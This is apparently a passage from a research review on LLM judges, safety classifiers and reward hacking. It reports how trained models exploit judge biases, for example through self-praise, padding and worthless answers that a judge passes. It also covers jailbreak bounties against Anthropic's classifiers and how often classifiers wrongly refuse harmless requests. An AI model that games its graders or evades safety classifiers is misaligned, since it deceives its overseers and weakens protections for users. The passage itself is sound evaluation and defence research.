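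Both judges are old (gpt-4o dates from 2024), so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model can do. The reference labels were written by language models that the benchmark's creators had calibrated against human annotations. Some of the judges' apparent errors may still be mistakes in those labels, and the labels may be less accurate in some subjects than in others.

### Comparisons of many judges

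Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger comparison, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. Their judges picked the better of two answers on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench the reference label is an expert's preference, while on JudgeBench it is which answer is objectively correct. A selection of the results shows how much this matters:

| Judge | Cohen's kappa on MT-Bench | Cohen's kappa on JudgeBench |
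|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 |

Over three generations, OpenAI models barely improved on MT-Bench but improved a great deal on JudgeBench. One plausible reason is that people disagree about which answer they prefer, and a better model can't remove that disagreement. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a team that chose it for its MT-Bench result would have got one of the worst judges of correctness.

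Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement makes judges look too good. On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78 if chance agreement is one-third, as they assume. A more likely reason is that their raw agreement figures left out pairs that people had called a tie, while their kappa figures apparently included them.

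Several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran with their built-in reasoning switched off to make the judges comparable. Those models might do better with it on.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that switching to a newer or larger judge does not guarantee improvement. They tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four datasets. Of the 18 single-step upgrades, only two gave a gain that was still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both were from the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, that upgrade raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%.

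The MiniMax releases never differed from their predecessors by more than 2.2 points on the paired comparisons, although the datasets were too small to rule out modest gains. These results show that a team can't assume a new judge is better without testing it, but four releases from one company are too few to conclude that upgrades generally don't help.

### Whether newer judges catch more bad outputs

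Recent judges do very well when they are told exactly what to check. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, has 109 criteria for its judge to apply. For each criterion, the task's author prepared one spreadsheet that met it and another with an unambiguous violation that wasn't easy to notice. Over three runs, the judge missed 11 of 327 violations, or 3.4%, and wrongly failed one of 327 good examples.

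*CheckerBench* (2026) reports similarly good results for Claude Opus 5 in assessing tools that search code for security flaws. People labelled the same items without seeing Claude's verdicts. Claude answered yes on 23 of the 268 items where most labellers had said no, and no on 21 of the 332 where most had said yes.

Judging is also easier when the judge has the right answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge another model's answers to 600 difficult exam questions, with the correct answers supplied. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on it.

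Judges do much worse when they have to work out for themselves whether a difficult piece of work is right. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this on code changes that 35 AI coding agents had submitted for 250 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw the problem and the proposed change, and the reference label was whether the change had passed the benchmark's tests. These were the median error rates:

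| Judge | Failed changes that it passed | Successful changes that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |

GPT-6 Sol caught more bad changes than the other two judges, partly because it was stricter with all changes, good or bad. It was also better at telling good changes from bad, since the sum of its sensitivity and specificity was higher than either of the others'. But it still let through 40% of failed changes, which makes it a weak runtime gate.

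Stronger judges have therefore nearly closed the gap for explicit criteria that they can check one at a time, but not for difficult work that they must assess without a correct answer. No study here gave old and new judges the same pass-or-fail task under the same conditions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. JudgeBench is the best evidence of progress on a fixed set of questions, but choosing the correct answer from a pair is easier than deciding whether a single answer is good enough.

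### Strict judges and lenient judges

Some judges are too strict. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares judges with legal experts. The Claude and Gemini judges made more than three false fails for every false pass. GPT-5.4 made about 1.3, and the benchmark uses it because its errors are more balanced.

That balance partly reflects the mix of items. The experts passed 67.7% of them, so there were about twice as many chances to make a false fail as a false pass. GPT-5.4 was about 1.6 times as likely to be wrong about an unacceptable item as about an acceptable one.

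Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the choice of model largely determined which kind of mistake a judge made. On items where nearly all the judge set-ups agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a false fail and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass. Switching from a minimal prompt to a long, detailed one reduced the share of the judges' errors that were false passes from 81.3% to 52.4%. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference.

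Changing the judge can change a release decision even when the ranking of models stays mostly the same. *SpatialChain* (2026) tests whether models that interpret images reach correct answers by sound reasoning or by shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge, graded 26% of Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers as shortcuts, while GPT-5.6 graded 59% as shortcuts. The two judges ranked nine models in much the same order, but a gate that allowed at most 40% shortcuts would have passed Qwen3-VL-8B with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and failed it with GPT-5.6.

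### Executable tests that reject correct code

Running the code does not necessarily avoid these problems, because somebody has to write the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The company chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems.

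In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that nobody had requested. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.

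OpenAI deliberately audited problems that were hard for a model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved. The flawed problems may not be the same as the unsolved ones, but flawed tests could have accounted for many of the failures.

Three experts had reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove this kind of flaw, but some flaws remained. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

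The audit makes Li's results harder to interpret, because they use the same benchmark's tests as reference labels. If a test rejects a good change and the judge passes it, Li counts the judge's correct decision as a false pass. Li treats the test results as a reference standard rather than the truth, and an independent human review of the changes is still pending. The 40% for GPT-6 Sol may therefore be too high, though nobody yet knows by how much.

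### What the judge can see

Automated checks can also pass bad work, usually because they don't cover the part that contains the error. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with simulated patient files. In 38 cases, the agent placed an order without first making a laboratory check that it should have made. The benchmark's grader passed all 38 because it checked the order and not the steps before it.

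Six freely downloadable models also judged the records. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell a faulty run from its correct original. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it received, they caught 71% to 96% of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of the correct runs.

The judges still caught only about half of the cases in which an agent misreported a clinical value. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts in which a judge had rated a run safe, and in nine of them the judge had noted in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record. Showing judges the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching these errors. Medical training didn't help either, since MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses that the other judges caught.

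Giving a judge more information doesn't always help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell when an agent had wrongly reported success. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, so newer models may do better.

### Panels of judges

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much adding more of them helps. Yang and colleagues asked the smallest Qwen3 model for several verdicts on each item and took the majority. Accuracy rose from 46.3% with one verdict to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

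Using different models solves only part of the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three general language models repeated a specialised judge's wrong answers on medical items 56% of the time, about twice as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated to that judge's errors. In Ghafouri's test, the best single judge's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 0.81, compared with about 0.85 for all six judges together.

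Panels are more useful for estimating an average. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three models' ratings of how positive or toxic a sentence was, the deviation from people's ratings fell by more than a third. If the models' biases run in opposite directions, they can cancel out in an average, even if none of the models is right about a particular sentence.

Combining different kinds of check looks more promising. Ghafouri wrote a rule-based checker that caught every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong medical codes. A majority of the judges caught all the wrong codes, and together the two methods found 97% of the planted errors. The test can't show how many good runs the checker would reject, because Ghafouri used only runs that passed the checker as correct examples.

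### Order, length and model family

When judges compare two answers, the order can affect the verdict. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should have picked each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of this, GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3, and Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, so swapping the answers reveals this bias but repeating the same test doesn't.

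Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers. This matters for a release gate that compares two versions side by side, but not for a runtime gate that evaluates one answer at a time.

The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is mixed. In the 21-judge comparison, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's choice was never above 0.011. But Yang and colleagues added meaningless padding to answers and measured a bias of about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges and 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model. The two measures use different scales, and padding is a more direct test because it changes the length without improving the answer. A judge could have no general preference for long answers and still favor padded ones.

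It is harder to measure whether judges favour their own model family, because a judge that prefers its own answers may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how other judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Hiding the model names removed only about 8% of the effect, which suggests that judges mostly respond to something in the answer itself.

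Other studies find smaller or inconsistent effects. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews experiments that found same-family effects of 3 to 12 points. It also cites a study of 20 judges choosing between equally good answers, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine did the opposite.

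*Legal Research Bench* reports that judges were not lenient toward models from their own provider, citing the finding that each judge agreed least with the experts about those models. Low agreement doesn't rule out leniency, because a judge that passed too many of those models' answers would also disagree with the experts.

A bias of a few points is small compared with a 40% false-pass rate, but it can still change the result of a close comparison between two models. Using a judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution, although it won't remove a preference that all the families share.

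### Other tasks, newer systems and optimisation

An error rate from one of these tests describes one judge on one set of outputs. Li found that, even on the same task, judges passed more failed changes when a more capable agent had written them. The pattern held in a follow-up with eight versions of another coding agent on the same 250 problems, where the correlation between capability and false passes was 0.944. Better agents may write more convincing failures, but the pattern could also arise if they write more good changes that the benchmark's tests wrongly reject.

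Reusing old error rates made comparisons worse here, as it had in Fiedler's data. When Li corrected a new version's score with error rates measured on the old version, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. The 19.5 figure is unstable because about a quarter of the resamples used to measure its uncertainty gave no usable result. Still, the increase casts doubt on the assumption behind the regression on student feedback.

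Labelling the new version's outputs avoids the problem, but the judge then adds little. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the uncertainty about the difference between two versions by only 5%.

The 3.4% miss rate in *MBABench-2.0* applies to violations that people planted, one at a time, in otherwise good spreadsheets. The judge could miss more of an agent's own mistakes, which may be subtler or occur several at a time in the same spreadsheet.

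None of these experiments trained a model to pass the judge being tested, so they don't measure how much the false-pass rate could rise if a model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

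## Safety classifiers in tests and in live traffic

A runtime gate has to handle whatever users send, which may differ greatly from a test set. Anthropic has published laboratory results and traffic figures for the safety classifiers that stop Claude from helping people build weapons. The laboratory tests measure false passes and false fails, but the traffic figures show only how often the gate refuses.

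### A written list as the standard

The standard for these classifiers is a written list of restricted and permitted topics, called a constitution. Sharma and colleagues published the one they used for chemical weapons. The restricted topics are acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading purchase controls. The list of permitted topics is much longer and includes common medicines, the chemistry of cooking and school laboratory work.

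The permitted part also includes making counterfeit money and running a phishing scam. Claude's safety training has to handle those, because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons. Passing an answer about counterfeiting is therefore correct for this classifier, although an outsider testing it on crime in general would count that as a false pass.

A language model without the usual safety training generates the training examples by writing requests for each category and then answering them. A second model removes accidental refusals, and further steps add translated and reworded versions of the examples. Sharma and colleagues add harmless text collected from contractors, then train one classifier to read the user's message and another to read Claude's answer as it appears.

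Adding training examples generated from the permitted half of the list also improved the classifiers' detection of attacks by more than 40%. A classifier trained on few harmless chemistry questions tends to give them high scores, so the threshold has to be higher to let them through, and more attacks then fall below it.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold stops more harmful answers and more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false fails they would accept on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench, a test for unnecessary refusals. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on WildChat's longer conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench. The whole system could wrongly refuse at most 5% of WildChat's single questions.

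They chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while meeting these limits. This procedure sets a maximum for false fails but not for false passes, which are the attacks the classifiers still miss.

An earlier prototype, built to put security first, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. About 183 actively took part, and none found one in an estimated 3,000-plus hours of trying. The result was encouraging, but few people would use a chatbot that refused almost half their requests.

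### The January 2025 results

The improved version for chemical weapons was much more usable. In an automated test, Claude alone refused 14% of the attacks, and Claude with the classifiers refused more than 95%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 sampled conversations by 0.38 percentage points. This increase is based on about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly have been between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

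Sharma and colleagues also used the improved method with a list covering biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. The false-fail rate on traffic was then about 1.74%, more than four times the increase for chemical weapons alone. This suggests that a wider standard can cause many false fails even when the classifiers are built the same way.

There were also large differences between users that the average doesn't show. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in ordinary traffic. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so some of the mistakes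 probably happened because the small ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

A classifier can also flag a harmful answer too late. In a test on 10,000 answers to attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of the attacks the user would already have seen harmful text when the classifier stopped the answer. During the bounty programme, a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed that fault.

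### A cheap check followed by a costlier one

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes a successor that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude already computes internally while it writes, so it adds very little computation. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a second classifier, made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the question and the answer together. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

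The probe sent about 5.5% of production traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage released about 99% of what the probe flagged. This many false alarms from the probe is acceptable because they use extra computing power but don't block anyone's answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this system with three others that Anthropic built:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Refusals on production traffic | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts |
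|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

In a caption, the paper describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate in the first week after deployment, but in the main text it attributes the figure to a shadow deployment throughout December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a classifier usually scores real traffic without blocking any of it. Either way, the figure comes from the system's earliest use on real traffic, and the rate may have changed since.

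The new system's 0.05% refusal rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% from Anthropic's own rebuild of the older design. The paper also compares it with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold, but the rebuild is the fairer comparison. The new system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate systems. Its clearest advantage is that it uses about one twenty-ninth of the older design's compute.

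Thresholds that produce equal refusal rates in testing can produce different rates in live traffic. Anthropic set both the older design and the single-classifier system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but in production the older design refused almost twice as much.

### How strong the evidence on attacks is

Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the newest system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, defined as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

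Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design, but they made 695,000 attempts. If both systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and replaced half the questions between the campaigns. The new system may well be stronger, but the results from people paid to attack it don't establish how much stronger.

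Whether testers find a successful attack also depends on who they are. In the bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the system that used a small classifier followed by a larger one, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Another language model used a rubric to judge which answers counted as successes. Sharma and colleagues found that their version of this judge had trouble telling general knowledge from usable instructions, so the count of successful attacks wrongly includes some answers and leaves out others.

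### Classifiers that never reject anything

Anthropic's figures describe classifiers for one narrow kind of harm. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 safety classifiers in eight fields, including finance, law and social media. Its benchmark uses more than 1,000 rules drawn from over 150 policy documents. Language models wrote harmful examples that broke each rule and harmless ones on the same subject, and the benchmark has about equal numbers of both.

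In finance, the results varied enormously. The range in the last column covers five sets of examples, each based on a different organisation's guidance:

| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 2 (Meta) | 83% | 69–78% |
| LlamaGuard 3, 1B (Meta) | 45% | 43–48% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 53% | 9–15% |
| Granite Guardian, 3B (IBM) | 86% | 2–6% |
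| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 77% | under 1% |
| LLM Guard (running on GPT-4o) | 76% | 0–0.2% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0% | 0% |

Azure Content Safety and LLM Guard both have almost no false fails, but Azure Content Safety has so few because it passes everything, including harmful requests. For a bank, this is effectively the same as having no gate. OpenAI's older text moderation service and the smaller version of Google's ShieldGemma also passed everything. Microsoft may have designed its service for other kinds of content, since it caught 11–13% of the harmful social-media examples.

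The main score that Kang and colleagues report, F1, can hide this kind of failure. F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. LlamaGuard 2 scored 64.6 out of 100 in finance. A classifier that rejected everything would score 66.7 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

Kang and colleagues also conclude that small classifiers sometimes beat larger ones, partly because the 1B version of LlamaGuard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8B version (0.485 against 0.423). That is poor evidence that the 1B version is the better gate, because in finance it flagged harmful and harmless requests about equally often, as a coin toss would, and a coin toss would get an F1 of about 0.5.

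The same classifier can also perform very differently across fields. WildGuard rejected under 1% of harmless finance requests. In online communities, it caught 88.3% of harmful items with an F1 of 74.3, which implies that about 64% of its flags were right. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, it must have rejected roughly 49% of the harmless ones. The 49% figure is an estimate from two published averages, but rounding can't explain a gap this large.

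A classifier's error rates can change with how much of a conversation it is given. On finance examples based on guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, NVIDIA's Aegis Permissive rejected 0.3% of harmless requests when given only the requests, but 19.2% when also given a model's answers. MDJudge 2, from OpenSafetyLab, caught 58.9% of harmful requests without the answers and none with them. A company that wants to check outputs therefore can't rely on a test that used only requests.

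The table shows why a vendor's false-fail rate means little without the catch rate and the field in which the vendor measured both. It isn't a buying guide, because the examples are artificial and the products have probably changed since June 2025.

### Refusals that come from the model

A user who gets a refusal often can't tell whether it came from the classifier or the model behind it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put the WildGuard classifier in front of two freely downloadable models and sent each combination 100 harmful prompts written to get past safeguards. They could tell which had refused because the classifier always returned the same message.

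WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 prompts when it screened them as the attacker had sent them. The models themselves refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard produced only 41–45% of the refusals that a results table would normally attribute to it. Its real contribution may be even smaller, because the models might also have refused some of the prompts it blocked.

The simplest way to measure what a classifier adds is to run the same model without it. Sharma and colleagues did this for the chemistry conversations, so they could separate Claude's 3.6% from the classifiers' extra 3.4%. The newer system's 0.05% counts only what the classifiers flagged, so users of Claude will see more refusals than that.

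### Why false passes are hard to find in traffic

False fails are fairly easy to study in live traffic. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges produce 500 refusals, which people can read and label, and users may complain about the mistaken ones. Even without labels, the share of exchanges wrongly refused can't exceed the 0.05% refused in total.

False passes are among the other 999,500 exchanges, which the gate passed. Suppose ten exchanges in a million are harmful and the gate catches nine. Reviewers would have to read about three million randomly chosen passed exchanges for a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass. They would also need enough expertise to recognise it, and the user who received the answer has no reason to report it.

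The refusal rate is a poor indicator of whether the gate is catching harmful exchanges. If the gate stopped catching them, refusals would fall from 500 per million to 491, a change that ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide. When bad outputs are rare, as they are here, nearly all of any gate's refusals could be mistakes even if the gate is working well.

To search more efficiently for missed harmful exchanges, a company can read exchanges that scored just below the threshold and weight them by how common they are. In Anthropic's two-stage system, this could reveal mistakes among the 5.5% of exchanges that reach the second classifier, but it would rarely find a harmful exchange that the first-stage probe had scored as clearly harmless.

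*Constitutional Classifiers++* measures false passes through red-teaming and publishes no false-pass rate for live traffic. Red-teaming shows whether a particular group of testers could get past the classifier in a given time. To estimate a false-pass rate for real use from those results, Anthropic would also need to know how many users attempt something harmful and how skilled they are compared with the paid testers.

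## Experiments in which models are trained against a judge

If a judge passes 5% of bad outputs and makes each error independently, ten bad attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The 5% rate applies to outputs that nobody chose for their effect on the judge, so it is a poor guide to what gets through when a user, a program or a training process tries repeatedly and keeps whatever passes.

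### Repeated attempts at one gate

Real judges' errors are rarely independent. Suppose a judge has a blind spot on one prompt in ten, where it passes half of all bad outputs, and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average false-pass rate is still 5%, but at least one of ten bad attempts will pass on only about 10% of prompts. Correlated errors therefore make a gate more resistant to simple repetition but much weaker against a system that learns, because the system can keep using a blind spot that worked once.

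Some attempts are also good. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the chance of ending up with a good output after N attempts:

chance = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the share of attempts that are good and pass, and s is the share that pass at all. With more attempts, the chance approaches a / s, the share of passed outputs that are good. The table uses a judge that passes 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones:

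| Attempts allowed | Model right 20% of the time: good / bad output delivered | Model right 1% of the time: good / bad output delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% / 4% | 0.9% / 5% |
| 10 | 75% / 17% | 7% / 38% |
| No limit | 82% / 18% | 15% / 85% |

On the harder task, most outputs that pass after a retry are bad. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later passes came mostly from hard tasks, where false passes were more likely.

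Other systems generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves an upper limit on how much the judge overrates the winner on average. If the judge's errors have roughly bell-shaped tails, the limit is √(2 ln K) standard deviations for K candidates, or about 2.1 for ten and 3.7 for a thousand. The proof covers a search that learns from earlier scores only if the judge stays as accurate on the new candidates, and training can reduce that accuracy.

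People also attack judges deliberately, with outputs written to win a pass instead of to do the task.

### How training amplifies a bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is anything the judge consistently rewards that doesn't make the answer better, such as length or a confident tone. Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

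Most of the experiments below use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one answer has a true quality of 0.6 and another 0.5, but the judge adds 0.2 to the second answer's score because of its confident tone. Training then reinforces the worse answer, and confident answers become more common in the next batch.

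Random grading errors can also reward bad answers, but they contain no general pattern for a model to learn. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this with a grader that accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. The model had only memorised individual wrong answers that the grader happened to accept.

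The classic study of this problem, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), used reward models, which are trained to score answers. According to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 study showed that true quality, measured by a separate "gold" score, rises, peaks and then falls as optimisation continues.

Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same curve with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate set of questions. GPT-4o-mini's score is the proxy score, because it stands in for quality during training, and Claude's is the reference score. Both rose until about step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2%. The reference score then fell, but a team that saw only the proxy score would have missed this,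 because the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 points.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, compares two training judges. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers but was not used in training.

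Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly passed. They counted a new pass as mistaken only if all three panel members rejected it, so they probably missed some mistakes.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Macro-F1 against medical experts | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| New passes that were mistaken, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
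| New passes that were mistaken, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
| HealthBench score of the trained model, best and final | 0.293, then 0.277 | 0.319, then 0.316 |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for passes and one for fails. When the two judges were compared with human experts on medical answers, their macro-F1 scores were only about four points apart, but by the end of training roughly two-thirds of the weak judge's new passes were mistaken. The share of mistaken passes also rose with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, again starting near 39% and increasing by about 25 points.

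The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against the experts, hardly better than GPT-OSS-120B. The panel is a better reference mainly because it requires three companies' models to agree.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 mistaken passes and sorted the explanations into three types. In 36% of cases the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, in 35% it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted something related but not specific enough. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, and the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

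A strong judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

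The rubrics help explain this reversal. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain and under 9% on errors or things to avoid, so adding material was the easiest way to raise a score. But the comparison without a rubric also had a written standard, since its prompt told the judges to score conciseness and to mark down long answers that contained errors. Part of the reversal is therefore a disagreement between the two standards, although the loss in factual correctness is harder to explain this way.

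Penalising length directly can shorten a model's answers without lowering its score. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and its answers to health questions averaged 3,869 characters. With a length penalty, the average fell to 1,815 characters and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

### Which flaws training finds

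In ordinary training, nobody knows how much of a rising score is bias. Wang and colleagues got around this in June 2026 by planting the biases themselves. One judge graded each answer normally, and a second added a 0.5 bonus if the answer had a chosen feature. They tried four features on two kinds of task, and training exploited six of the eight combinations. The table shows the step at which this began:

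| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases wishing the user well | not exploited | 68 |
| A fixed format | 301 | not exploited |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |

Models learned a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it, presumably because the feature became more common as their answers improved. Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. The model trained on medical questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

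A general test can fail to detect this. After one model learned to praise itself while training on instructions, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, a general chatbot benchmark graded by a language model, went from 10.3 to 10.5.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (November 2026) asked whether a team can predict the flaw before training. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept for mathematics problems. They calculated the "exposure" of each kind by multiplying how often the model produced it by how often the judge passed it.

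Suppose the model writes 256 answers at each step. It produces one kind of worthless answer 4% of the time, and the judge passes 30% of those, so about 3.1 earn a reward. It produces another kind 1% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of those, so about 2.3 earn a reward. The first kind has the higher exposure, although the judge is much better at catching it.

The model being trained exploited a flaw in the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-pass rate alone was enough to predict that flaw in six. Overall accuracy did not help in choosing between two related judges. On hard problems, the model exploited the judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

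All 12 runs used hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight tries. When most answers in a group fail, an undeserved pass stands out and affects training about 2.6 times as much as it does on the easy problems.

These worthless answers were initially rare, at 19 in 174,760, so Lyu and colleagues had to teach the model to produce them, using about a quarter of the examples in a preliminary training stage. Three runs without this stage showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In six later runs, such answers made up only 3–3.8% of the examples, and exposure still predicted the first flaw every time. Exposure doesn't predict what happens afterwards, since a flaw that the judge passes more often can later take over.

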